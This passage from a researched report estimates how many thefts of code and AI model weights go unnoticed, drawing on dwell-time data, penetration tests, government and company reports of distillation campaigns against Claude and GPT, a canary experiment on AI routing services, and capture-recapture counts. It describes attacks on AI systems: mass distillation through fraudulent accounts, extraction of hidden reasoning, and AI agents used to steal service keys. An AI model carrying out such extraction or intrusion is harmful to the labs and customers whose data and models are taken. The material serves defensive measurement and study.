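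A thief who wants code for private use sends no ransom note, so the victim's staff or an outsider has to notice the intrusion. Intruders had been in the network for a median of 25 days when an outsider alerted the victim, compared with nine days when the victim noticed on its own.

### The BRICKSTORM campaign

*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes an espionage campaign against American law firms, technology companies and businesses that run software or office work for others. The campaign is named after BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder come back at will). The researchers, who work for Google and Mandiant, suspect hackers linked to China. The intruders went unnoticed for a mean of 393 days. A few very long stays can raise a mean considerably, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the medians above.

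In multiple cases, the intruders downloaded repositories from the victim's internal code store. Yoder and colleagues think data from such victims could help the hackers find unknown flaws in software and reach the victims' customers, both of which would be private uses.

The researchers didn't name the victims, so these thefts are missing from the list of 15 known cases. "Multiple" means at least two, and adding two private thefts would lower the observed release ratio from 47% to 41%. However, one of the victims could be a company already on the list, such as F5.

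Investigators often couldn't work out how the intruders had got in, because the victims' logs didn't go back far enough. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days. If an intruder has been inside for 393 days, the logs for the first 303 are gone, including those of the entry and perhaps the copying. Mandiant warns that a victim with such gaps may have to assume the worst about what the thief took. F5 could say which kinds of files its intruder had copied, but a company whose logs have expired may know only that somebody could have reached the code. The theft then fails at the second step of q, recognising what the thief took.

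Some victims nearly missed the intrusion. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM from the victim's systems, and investigators found it only in old backups. The intruders also favoured network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) explains that such devices have little storage, which often leaves security teams with few traces to confirm that an attacker was there.

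### SolarWinds and Nortel

Russian intelligence hackers were inside the systems of SolarWinds, an American company that sells network management software, by September 2019. From March 2020 they hid a backdoor in updates that up to 18,000 customers installed. Staff at FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, became suspicious when somebody registered a second phone to an employee's account. FireEye uncovered the operation while investigating its own breach, which it disclosed in December 2020. The hackers had by then been at work for at least 15 months.

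Wired reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department had seen an early sign of the operation in May 2020, when it noticed odd traffic from a server running the SolarWinds software, but that neither the department nor the investigators it called in had found the cause. In the same campaign, the hackers stole Microsoft's code in 2020–21. They first looked at the code in late November 2020, and the theft came to light within weeks, mainly because FireEye had just exposed them.

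Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecommunications equipment, had intruders for much longer. In February 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers who appeared to be working from China had been in its network since at least 2000. They used the passwords of seven senior managers, including the chief executive, and took technical papers, research reports and business plans. In 2004 an employee noticed that an executive seemed to have downloaded an unusual set of documents, but the executive knew nothing about the download.

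After detecting the intrusion, Nortel changed the passwords, but the intruders apparently kept some access until 2009, the year the company went bankrupt. The dwell time was about four years measured to the first detection, or about nine measured to the intruders' last known access. The public learned of the intrusion 12 years after it began, from a newspaper that had spoken to the former employee who led the internal investigation.

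### The intrusions nobody finds

Every dwell time, including Nortel's, comes from an intrusion that somebody eventually noticed. An unnoticed intrusion has no detection date, so it can't enter the median. Mandiant's figures also cover only its own investigations, so they leave out victims who dealt with an intruder themselves or called another firm.

The median can therefore fall while more intrusions go unnoticed. In this invented example, criminals and spies each carry out the same number of intrusions in both years:

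| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal intrusions noticed after 10 days | 40 | 40 |
| Espionage intrusions noticed after 200 days | 50 | 20 |
| Espionage intrusions never noticed | 10 | 40 |
| Median dwell time of the noticed intrusions | 200 days | 10 days |
| Share of all intrusions never noticed | 10% | 40% |

Defenders found no intrusion sooner in the second year than in the first, and they missed four times as many. Anyone who saw only the median would think that they had become 20 times faster.

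A rising median can also reflect better detection. After Mandiant learned to recognise BRICKSTORM, some of its customers found the backdoor by searching their backups. Each old intrusion found this way raises the median. Mandiant attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to espionage and North Korean workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it observed in 2025, up from 8% the year before. Spies may have become more active, or investigators may have become better at finding them. Either change would raise the median.

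The long fall from 146 days is just as hard to interpret. Companies have probably become better at noticing intruders, since victims' own staff first discovered the intrusion in 52% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, up from 43% in 2024. But the mix of intruders also changed over the decade.

Dwell times are also a poor guide to thieves who don't stay. If intruders have the same chance of being noticed every day, and half are noticed within 122 days, as in Mandiant's espionage cases, then an intruder who copies the code and leaves after five days has only about a 3% chance of being noticed before leaving. The victim might still find traces later, but not after the logs expire. The chance isn't really the same every day, because copying a large file may set off an alarm. But 122 days is the median only for spies who were caught, so the chance of noticing a typical spy could be lower still.

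### Tests with a known number of intrusions

In an authorised penetration test, an organisation lets testers attack its systems to find weaknesses. The testers know how many intrusions they carried out, so they can calculate the share that the defenders missed. Investigators of real break-ins can't calculate this share because they never know the total number of intrusions.

*The U.S. Department of the Interior Needs To Better Protect Data Stored* (2024), a report by the department's Office of Inspector General, describes more than 100 tests over a week in which the office tried to take invented personal records out of one of the department's cloud systems. The office got out more than a gigabyte of data. The department neither blocked nor noticed any of the tests, including the last one, which the testers designed to set off its response.

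The department noticed none of the 100 tests, but they all ran against one system in one week, and a single ineffective safeguard could explain every failure, so the result is closer to one observation than to a hundred. If the tests had been independent, the result would mean that the department's chance of noticing such a theft was probably below 3%. The testers also started inside a copy of the system with the same data and security controls, so they measured whether the department would notice data leaving, not whether it would notice a break-in. Another safeguard did block dozens of attempts to contact websites known to be malicious.

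In early 2023, testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, broke into a large federal agency without warning its security team, imitating hackers working for a foreign state (CISA, 2024). They gained control of much of the network and reached some of the agency's most sensitive systems. After five months, the security team still hadn't identified the intrusion, and the testers ended that phase by telling the team about it, much as ransomware attackers tell their victims.

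People at the agency had seen parts of the attack. Security software had caught several of the testers' tools, but the staff didn't always check its alerts. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on the network without telling the security team. A fault in one of the testers' programs sent out eight gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's systems didn't classify it as unusual. At that rate, copying a terabyte of model weights would take 125 afternoons, but copying the largest LLaMA model would take only about 16.

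Results like these suggest that the chance of noticing a skilled intruder can be far below the 40% in the earlier invented example. If it were 10%, and the chances of recognising and disclosing the theft stayed the same, q would fall from 5% to 1.25% and the true release ratio from 7% to 2%. Two government tests can't establish a general rate, though, and agencies may be more likely to publish a test that went badly, because others can learn more from it.

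### Why an AI laboratory may differ

A well-guarded AI laboratory might notice much more than the two government organisations did. It can focus its monitoring on the few places where it keeps its weights, limit how much data may leave them, and keep logs for years. The large size of the weights also makes their theft easier to notice.

Some of the differences favour the thief. Testers work under rules and deadlines, while an intelligence service can wait for years or recruit an employee. Laboratory staff may also need to move weights between machines, which makes an unauthorised copy harder to tell from an authorised one.

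Outside testers have recently broken into systems at two leading laboratories, but neither case shows how well a laboratory would notice the theft of model weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that the start-up Cathedral used AI agents to enter some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, that it had cut off access the same day, and that the agents had not reached source code or weights. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the rules of its reward programme for security researchers by not disclosing everything it had done. If so, even this test provides no reliable count of the actions that Anthropic could have detected.

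In September 2026, researchers from the security company Hacktron AI said they had gained access to OpenAI's code repositories in less than 72 hours, according to CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT*. They reported the weakness to OpenAI immediately, so nobody can tell how long an intruder who kept quiet would have gone unnoticed.

A laboratory could measure its detection rate by running repeated, unannounced tests against the systems that hold its weights, and could publish the number of tests and the number its staff noticed. If the staff noticed all of 20 independent tests, the true chance of missing one could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level, and a foreign intelligence service might be harder to notice than the testers.

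## Intelligence reporting and records from the thief's side

An intelligence service that reads a thief's messages or has an informant on the thief's staff may know about thefts that the victim missed. It publishes little of what it learns this way, and when it does publish, it usually gives its conclusion without the evidence.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, joined CISA and the FBI in accusing six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American AI models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since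 at least late 2024.

The accusation concerns distillation, not theft of weights, so it doesn't affect the release ratio. The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. They also said DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it omitted the cost of data obtained from American models.

According to the agencies, all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a much weaker claim than direction, because a government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it or received anything from it.

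The passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models the companies copied, when they copied them and the skills they were after. The passages include no extracts from logs and don't explain how the agencies know who sent the requests. Some details, such as Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-4o data to train its Kimi K2 model, would be hard to see from an American server. Readers can't tell whether the agencies had an informant, intercepted messages or drew an inference from public material.

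Some of the dates in the agencies' account don't fit. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek copied 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, and two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out that August and September respectively. DeepSeek updated both of its models during 2025, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but Sonnet 4.5 still falls outside the stated period. The Moonshot list also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The accusation could still be true despite these errors, but without the underlying evidence nobody outside the agencies can tell how extensive they are.

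China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it also called distillation common practice and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. A fuller text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* accuses Washington of using security agencies to protect individual companies' interests. The ministry therefore disputed both that the campaigns had happened as described and that distillation is wrong.

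The claim that companies commonly train models on a competitor's output has some support. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

Some evidence for the accusation comes from China. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* describes a study, led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that used deceptive prompts to elicit information about various models' origins. Responses from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and those from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. A model can also learn such answers from chatbot text on the open web, so the responses suggest distillation but don't show that anyone deliberately queried Claude or GPT.

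### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

The targeted companies have published more detail than the agencies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a June letter to two senators, it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, Kundu reports in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI described a different kind of campaign in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning, the record of intermediate steps that users don't normally see. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* is the source of the figures for that campaign and for another that Anthropic reported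 in September.

| Accused | Accuser | Period | Volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Anthropic | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 exchanges | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | Anthropic | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million exchanges | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Anthropic | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million exchanges | About 25,000 |
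| People associated with Moonshot, perhaps with others | OpenAI | July 2026 | 16,000 extraction requests | Over 4,000 |
| Moonshot | Anthropic | Ten days, reported in September 2026 | Almost 300,000 relayed requests | 5,380 |

The volumes aren't comparable. OpenAI counted only requests that fitted one extraction pattern and said that they did not necessarily succeed, while Anthropic's count includes everything the accounts asked. The 300,000 requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude came from its customers.

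Anthropic said it had attributed the three campaigns in its February report with "high confidence". It relied on internet addresses, on data attached to the requests and, in some cases, on other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

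OpenAI was more cautious. It could not determine whether all the operators belonged to one group and attributed only a "core cluster" to people associated with Moonshot, according to Asianet Newsable. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) noted that the company offered no hard evidence for that link. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

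The company figures don't entirely support the government's account. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's February report, which is hard to reconcile with distillation being the core of its work. But the advisory covers several American providers, and DeepSeek may have relied more on the others or on accounts that Anthropic never linked to it.

By November, OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The company had also made hidden reasoning harder to extract. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that one simulated attack's average success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

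### Why distillation is easier to see than a theft of weights

A company that distills Claude through Anthropic's service has to send every question to Anthropic. Anthropic can log the time, account, payment and full text, and each exchange gives it another chance to notice the campaign. If each exchange had a one-in-a-million chance of arousing suspicion (an invented figure), a campaign of 150,000 exchanges would have a 14% chance of being detected, and one of 3.4 million would have a 97% chance. A campaign as large as Alibaba's would almost certainly be caught. Known campaigns are therefore probably larger than typical ones.

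A thief may need only one successful transfer to take a model's weights. After that, the thief can run the model on their own computers, where the owner has no logs.

Distillation is also easier to recognise and less awkward to disclose. The victim knows which answers it gave, so it doesn't have to rely on expired logs to reconstruct what was taken. Admitting to fraudulent accounts is less embarrassing than admitting that someone copied the company's most valuable file. Disclosure can also serve a political purpose, as when Anthropic used its February report to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Each of the three steps that make up q, the chance that a private theft becomes publicly known, is therefore probably more likely to happen for distillation than for weight theft. A long list of distillation campaigns beside a short list of weight thefts doesn't show that thieves prefer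 distillation.

Even so, companies miss some distillation. Resellers mix distillation requests with ordinary traffic, and Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A small campaign could look like a heavy user. According to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*, Google reported an increase in distillation attempts in late 2025 without naming anyone. Some campaigns that companies notice therefore never appear in a list of accused firms.

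The campaigns provide a little indirect evidence about whether the weights were stolen. A laboratory that had a copy of Claude would have less reason to set up thousands of false accounts to query it, so the accused companies probably didn't have the weights of the models they were querying, or at least couldn't use them at that scale. But a Chinese intelligence service could have a copy without sharing it, and buying access through a reseller might cost less than running a stolen model on scarce chips.

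### Likelihood, confidence and the choice to publish

American intelligence analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which distinguishes likelihood from confidence. Likelihood is the probability that something is true, and "likely" means 55% to 80%. Confidence describes how good the evidence behind a judgement is, so an analyst can have high confidence that an event is unlikely.

If the agencies used "likely" in this sense, they left a 20% to 45% chance that the Chinese government was unaware of the campaigns. The standard binds the NSA and the FBI's intelligence staff, but not CISA, and a joint cybersecurity advisory may be worded more loosely.

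High confidence doesn't mean certainty. In October 2002, an American intelligence estimate expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but it did not. Companies use the same phrase without publishing a scale, so Anthropic's "high confidence" is informative mainly because the company also described the kinds of evidence it had.

Official assessments added to a list of thefts should keep their probabilities. If agencies judged each of ten separate thefts likely, meaning a 55 to 80 percent chance, the expected number of real ones would be between 5.5 and 8. Counting all ten would overstate the total, and omitting them all would understate it.

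A larger difficulty is that agencies choose what to publish, sometimes to warn possible victims. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists signs of distillation given in the September advisory, such as accounts that run around the clock without human pauses. The agencies also recommended altering the answers sent to confirmed distillers without telling them.

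Publication can also exert pressure. The White House made a similar accusation in an April 2026 memo that referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. President Trump was then preparing for a trip to Beijing, where he was expected to seek economic concessions, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The trip may help explain why the accusation became public then, though it doesn't make the claim less true.

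Agencies leave some thefts out of advisories to protect their sources, which also keeps some thefts out of court. Distillation is safer to discuss because officials can attribute their knowledge to the victims' logs. An American agency also has little reason to announce a theft that America or an ally committed, so advisories can't show how thefts are divided between countries.

### The Venona decryptions

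Records from the thief's side sometimes become public without an agency choosing when to release them. They are useful for counting because they can include a theft whether or not the victim noticed it. A researcher with a complete list of one thief's operations could check what share had already become public, which would be a direct estimate of q for that thief. No such list exists for stolen code or weights, but several partial ones exist in other fields.

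During the Second World War, Soviet intelligence officers in the United States sent Moscow coded telegrams about the people who worked for them. The code relied on pages of random numbers, and nobody could break it if the officers used each page only once. But in early 1942, Soviet printers produced duplicates of thousands of pages. American codebreakers began studying the telegrams in 1943, found the repetition, and continued the work, known as the Venona project, until 1980.

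In *Venona* (1999), the historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 citizens and residents of the United States who, according to decrypted Soviet telegrams, had covert relationships with Soviet intelligence. The true names of 171 are known, but the other 178 (51%) appear only under cover names that nobody has matched to a person. Some historians object that a mention in a telegram doesn't prove that someone knowingly spied, since officers also wrote about people they hoped to recruit.

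The count of 349 is also incomplete, because it leaves out any source who came up only in telegrams that codebreakers couldn't read. The NSA has said that codebreakers could read 49% of the telegrams sent from the KGB's New York office in 1944, 15% of those from 1943 and less than 2% of those from 1942.

Theodore Hall, one of the named sources, was a young physicist who gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb while working at Los Alamos. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but he admitted nothing. Prosecutors couldn't use the telegrams without revealing that Americans had read them, so he was never charged. The NSA began publishing the decryptions in 1995, about half a century after the espionage. A researcher who relied on court records would have missed Hall, even though the government had known about him for more than 40 years.

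The 51% figure from Venona is the share of sources whom investigators couldn't name, so it measures attribution and doesn't show that 51% of thefts of model weights are hidden. If a company announces that an unknown intruder copied its weights, the theft is public but unattributed. The figure also leaves out every theft the telegrams didn't mention. It comes from one country's network of human sources, many of whom acted out of political sympathy in wartime, and from a printing mistake that a modern intelligence service is unlikely to repeat.

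### The Farewell dossier

In 1981 and early 1982, a KGB officer named Vladimir Vetrov gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents on Soviet efforts to obtain Western technology. The French called him Farewell and shared the documents with the United States. The documents identified more than 200 officers collecting technology from KGB posts in the West and contained over 100 leads for finding the people those officers had recruited.

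Gus Weiss, who worked on the material as a White House official, described it in *The Farewell Dossier* (1996), an article in the CIA's journal. He wrote that the KGB had obtained so many documents and sample products since 1970 that Soviet research seemed to run largely on Western work. American officials had known that the Soviet Union wanted Western technology but had badly underestimated how much it was getting.

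Weiss's account is evidence that a large, organised programme can run for a decade without the victims understanding its scale. They had seen individual cases but not the programme that connected them. The account can't be used to calculate what percentage of the thefts American agencies already knew about, because it doesn't give that number.

Much of what the KGB collected was equipment, manuals and unclassified papers, and Soviet engineers had to build working copies, which sometimes took years. Western specialists could then examine a Soviet computer and recognise the design. By contrast, someone who steals AI model weights can run the model almost immediately on computers that no outsider sees. The Soviet programme also drew on thousands of Western companies and laboratories, while only a few companies hold the weights of leading AI models, and they can watch those files more closely.

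### The i-Soon files

In February 2024, someone posted on GitHub more than 570 files from i-Soon, a company that hacked foreign organisations for Chinese police and intelligence agencies. The files included contracts, sales documents and employees' chats. American prosecutors later charged eight i-Soon employees in absentia.

The Washington Post found a spreadsheet listing 80 foreign targets that i-Soon appeared to have breached. According to the list, the company had taken 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and three terabytes of call records from a South Korean phone company. If that is accurate, a fairly small contractor copied as much data as RAND assumed a leading model's weights would take up. File size may therefore be less of an obstacle than it seems, at least on loosely monitored networks.

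A list of 80 targets is close to what a researcher would need to estimate q. If, hypothetically, four of the 80 breaches had been public before the leak, the estimate would be 5%. Nobody appears to have published such a count. Security researchers linked i-Soon to hacking groups they were already following, so before the leak they knew something about the hackers but not most of their customers or victims.

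Even a precise count of i-Soon's thefts would be a poor guide to how often model weights are stolen. The company mainly targeted governments, phone companies and email accounts, not AI laboratories. It also had reason to exaggerate its successes to win contracts, so its list may include false claims, as an extortion gang's website may. The files are public only because i-Soon failed to keep them secret. An intelligence service that could steal a leading model would probably guard its records better, so leaks from the thief's side also overrepresent careless thieves.

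### A private stock of software flaws

People who find a flaw in a program can report it to the maker or keep it for themselves. If the maker doesn't know about the flaw, security specialists call it a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Intelligence services and criminals use zero-days to break into systems. Keeping a zero-day differs from keeping stolen code, but both are hard to count because outsiders can't see what people have kept.

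*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, uses rare data on more than 200 zero-day flaws from 2002 to 2016, provided by a group that develops ways of exploiting them. Almost 40% of the flaws were still publicly unknown at the time of the study. On average, 6.9 years passed between the group's discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws stayed undisclosed for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years.

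Ablon and Bogart also estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a given stock of flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, puts the figure at 15% to 20%, based on records of more than 4,300 flaws in widely used software such as the Chrome and Firefox browsers. For a stock of 200 flaws, the first estimate gives about 11 rediscoveries in the first year, and the second gives 30 to 40.

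The teams' data sources probably explain much of this gap. Herr, Schneier and Morris used flaws that people had reported to the software's makers, often in programs where many specialists search for the same kinds of mistake. A flaw that one person found and kept secret couldn't enter their data unless someone else reported it. Ablon and Bogart studied such secret flaws, but all of them came from one group, which may have chosen flaws that others were unlikely to find. Neither figure applies to all flaws, and the difference between them shows how much an estimate of hidden activity can depend on who supplied the records.

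Neither figure applies to stolen weights, because rediscovery has no equivalent there. Two specialists can independently find the same mistake in a browser because both can examine it. A second laboratory that trains a similar model ends up with different weights, which can't be used to tell whether somebody has stolen the first laboratory's. A stolen copy could therefore stay unknown for longer than a zero-day. But newer models soon overtake old ones, so a thief may have less reason to guard the copy after a few years.

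## Planted secrets, overlapping lists and surveys

Researchers can study theft without waiting for a thief, a victim or a spy to reveal it. They can plant a secret and watch for anyone using it, estimate the total number of thefts from the overlap between incomplete lists, or ask companies in confidence what they have lost.

### The Dragos experiment

A canary is a planted secret with no legitimate use, such as the password to an empty account. Anyone who tries the password must have taken it from where the owner planted it, or got it from someone who did. Even an owner who missed the break-in learns of the theft when someone tries the password.

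From July to November 2026, HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos, led a team that sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing canaries. Many businesses buy access to AI models through a router, a company that forwards each prompt to one of many hosting providers. Some prompts also pass through resellers, and every company on the route may be able to read the prompt. The team mapped about 2,000 routes, and hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*.

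The canaries included unique web addresses and working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. When somebody used a key, Moore could therefore look up which provider had received it.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported breaches at three hosting providers. In the most serious one, attackers stole a couple of hundred AWS keys, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's services, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. UA.News adds that the attackers looked for stored files and passwords and created their own users so they could return. A provider had rejected some of the stolen prompts before any model processed them, so Moore inferred that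 the attackers were copying prompts at the entrance to the provider's systems.

Under30CEO also reports that none of the three providers knew of its breach until Dragos raised the alarm. This is the experiment's most important detail for counting hidden thefts, but it comes from a website for young entrepreneurs, not from the providers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July and reports that people were still using planted keys and links in November. If that provider didn't know, it may have missed the theft for up to four months.

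The router OpenRouter dropped three providers after the experiment. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* identifies them as Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Network Security Magazine says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos had named them. The companies gave different accounts of what went wrong. Together AI said that an AI coding agent had exposed a credential on GitHub, which let an outsider download stored prompts from June and July. Phala said that an attacker had compromised one of its servers on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita said that a routing mistake had sent some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax itself, a Chinese developer, from 28 May to 11 November.

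The companies that OpenRouter dropped may therefore not be the three that Dragos found had been breached. Novita's account also shows that a canary can prove a secret has travelled without proving that anyone stole it. The same doubt applies to another of Moore's findings. According to UA.News, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the planted web addresses after more than half of the requests to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention". Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a case in which somebody in China opened a link 24 days after the team had sent it. If the laboratory received those prompts while running its models, it may have broken a promise about privacy, but it did not need to breach another company's systems to get them.

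### What a canary can't detect

Moore's results are strong evidence that outsiders were taking data from AI companies unnoticed, but they don't show how much. A couple of hundred keys is about 0.01% of two million prompts, but the attackers could have copied far more prompts and tried only some of the keys. They almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers processed those alongside the bait. Techno-Science points out that the results also can't be extended to every AI company.

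A canary reveals a theft only if the thief uses it. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 criminal groups and 20 intelligence services each copy a set of prompts, and that 90% of the groups but only 5% of the services try the planted keys. The team would detect 18 criminal groups and one intelligence service. Canaries can therefore find thefts that the victims missed and still give a skewed picture of who the thieves are.

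Thieves may also wait weeks to exploit a leaked key. In June 2024, researchers at the security company Permiso deliberately exposed an AWS key on GitHub. Attackers tried it within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when somebody ran more than 75,000 prompts through the account in two days, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. If the researchers had stopped watching after a month, they would have seen only the early attempts.

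The Dragos canaries also could not have revealed a theft of model weights. Moore planted them in prompts, and an intruder who copied a model file from the same provider would have had no reason to touch them. A laboratory could store a bait key beside its weights, or create a decoy model file that no employee has a reason to open. Either might catch an intruder who was looking around, but a thief who already knew, perhaps from an employee, which file to copy could avoid the bait.

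Decoys occasionally reveal more than a single theft. In autumn 2026, attackers used AI agents to steal keys to AI services, and some of the agents sent requests to decoy systems run by Amazon. The requests contained the agents' working notes, which named hundreds of targets, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*. Amazon warned that the attackers hadn't necessarily breached every target. The notes are still unusually valuable because, like the i-Soon files, they come from the attackers.

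### Estimating a total from two lists

To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. If 40% of a second catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of all the fish. Capture–recapture applies the same reasoning to any two incomplete lists of the same thing.

Suppose court records contain 60 thefts of source code and investigators' records contain 50, with 20 thefts on both lists. The court records include 20 of the investigators' 50 cases, or 40%. If they also include 40% of all thefts, their 60 cases imply a total of 150:

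estimated total = first list × second list ÷ cases on both lists = 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

Together the lists contain 90 different thefts (60 + 50 − 20), so an estimated 60 thefts are on neither.

This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a theft more or less likely to be on the other, and that all thefts are equally likely to appear on both. Both lists must cover the same kinds of theft over the same period. Researchers must also match the entries correctly, and every entry must be a real theft. The next table shows what the estimate from the same two lists should have been if one of these assumptions had failed.

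| What went wrong | Corrected calculation | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators copied 10 of the shared cases from court records | 60 × 40 ÷ 10 | 240 |
| Five victims didn't call investigators because they had already gone to court | 60 × 55 ÷ 25 | 132 |
| Employees' thefts are easier to find than spies' thefts | (48 × 32 ÷ 19) + (12 × 18 ÷ 1) | 297 |
| Five thefts appear under different names on the two lists | 60 × 50 ÷ 25 | 120 |
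| 15 of the investigators' unshared cases never happened | 60 × 35 ÷ 20 | 105 |
| 20 of the investigators' unshared cases are older than the court records | 60 × 30 ÷ 20 | 90 |

In the row on employees and spies, employees committed 48 of the 60 thefts in the court records and 32 of the 50 in the investigators' records, and 19 of those thefts are on both lists. Spies committed the rest, and only one of their thefts is on both lists. Estimating the two groups separately nearly doubles the total, but most of the increase depends on that one shared case. If two of the spies' thefts were on both lists, the estimated total would be 189.

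Lists of real code thefts would have most of these problems. Prosecutors and investigators often hear of a theft from the same victim, which makes their lists overlap too much and the estimate too low. The published account of the BRICKSTORM campaign does not name the victims, so nobody outside the investigation could match them to another list. False claims can distort the estimate even more. If the investigators had added the 190 victims that the gang 0APT invented, the estimate would have risen from 150 to 720 (60 × 240 ÷ 20).

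With a third list, researchers can estimate whether two of the lists overlap more than they would by chance, but they still have to assume that no further dependence links all three.

### Ransomware in the Netherlands

Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, applied the method to attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022. They used 434 police reports, 69 cases from a leading firm that helps companies recover from attacks, and 61 entries from ransomware gangs' websites. They matched these records by company name, company size and date, which left 477 separate attacks.

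| Company size | Attacks on at least one list | Estimated hidden attacks (95% interval) | Estimated total | Share on a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 employees) | 57 | 81 (55–123) | 138 | 41.4% |
| Medium (51–250) | 88 | 131 (98–190) | 219 | 40.2% |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 2,373 (1,273–7,057) | 2,705 | 12.3% |

Victims reported about 35% of the attacks on large companies to the police, or 48 out of 138. The paper's abstract gives this share as 41.4%, but that is the share of attacks on at least one of the three lists, or 57 out of 138.

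The data on large companies also show how using only two lists can produce an estimate that is too low. The recovery firm's list included 11 attacks on large companies, and 10 of them were also in the police reports. Those two lists alone would have given an estimate of 53 attacks (48 × 11 ÷ 10), fewer than the 57 already on record. Large companies that hired the firm evidently tended to go to the police as well. Meurs and colleagues allowed for this link in their model and let the chance of appearing on the lists vary with company size.

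The researchers judged the estimate for small companies unreliable. The police reports included 303 attacks on small companies, but only 10 were on another list, so a few more or fewer matches would change the total considerably. The estimated number of hidden attacks ranged from 751 to 11,978, depending on which links between the lists the researchers allowed for.

The estimates for large companies are steadier, but they still depend on the model's assumptions. Allowing for a link between police reports and the gangs' websites raised the estimate of hidden attacks on large companies from 81 to 169, and that model fit slightly better by one standard measure. Meurs and colleagues attributed the increase to the small companies, because the estimate returned to 81 when they left those companies out.

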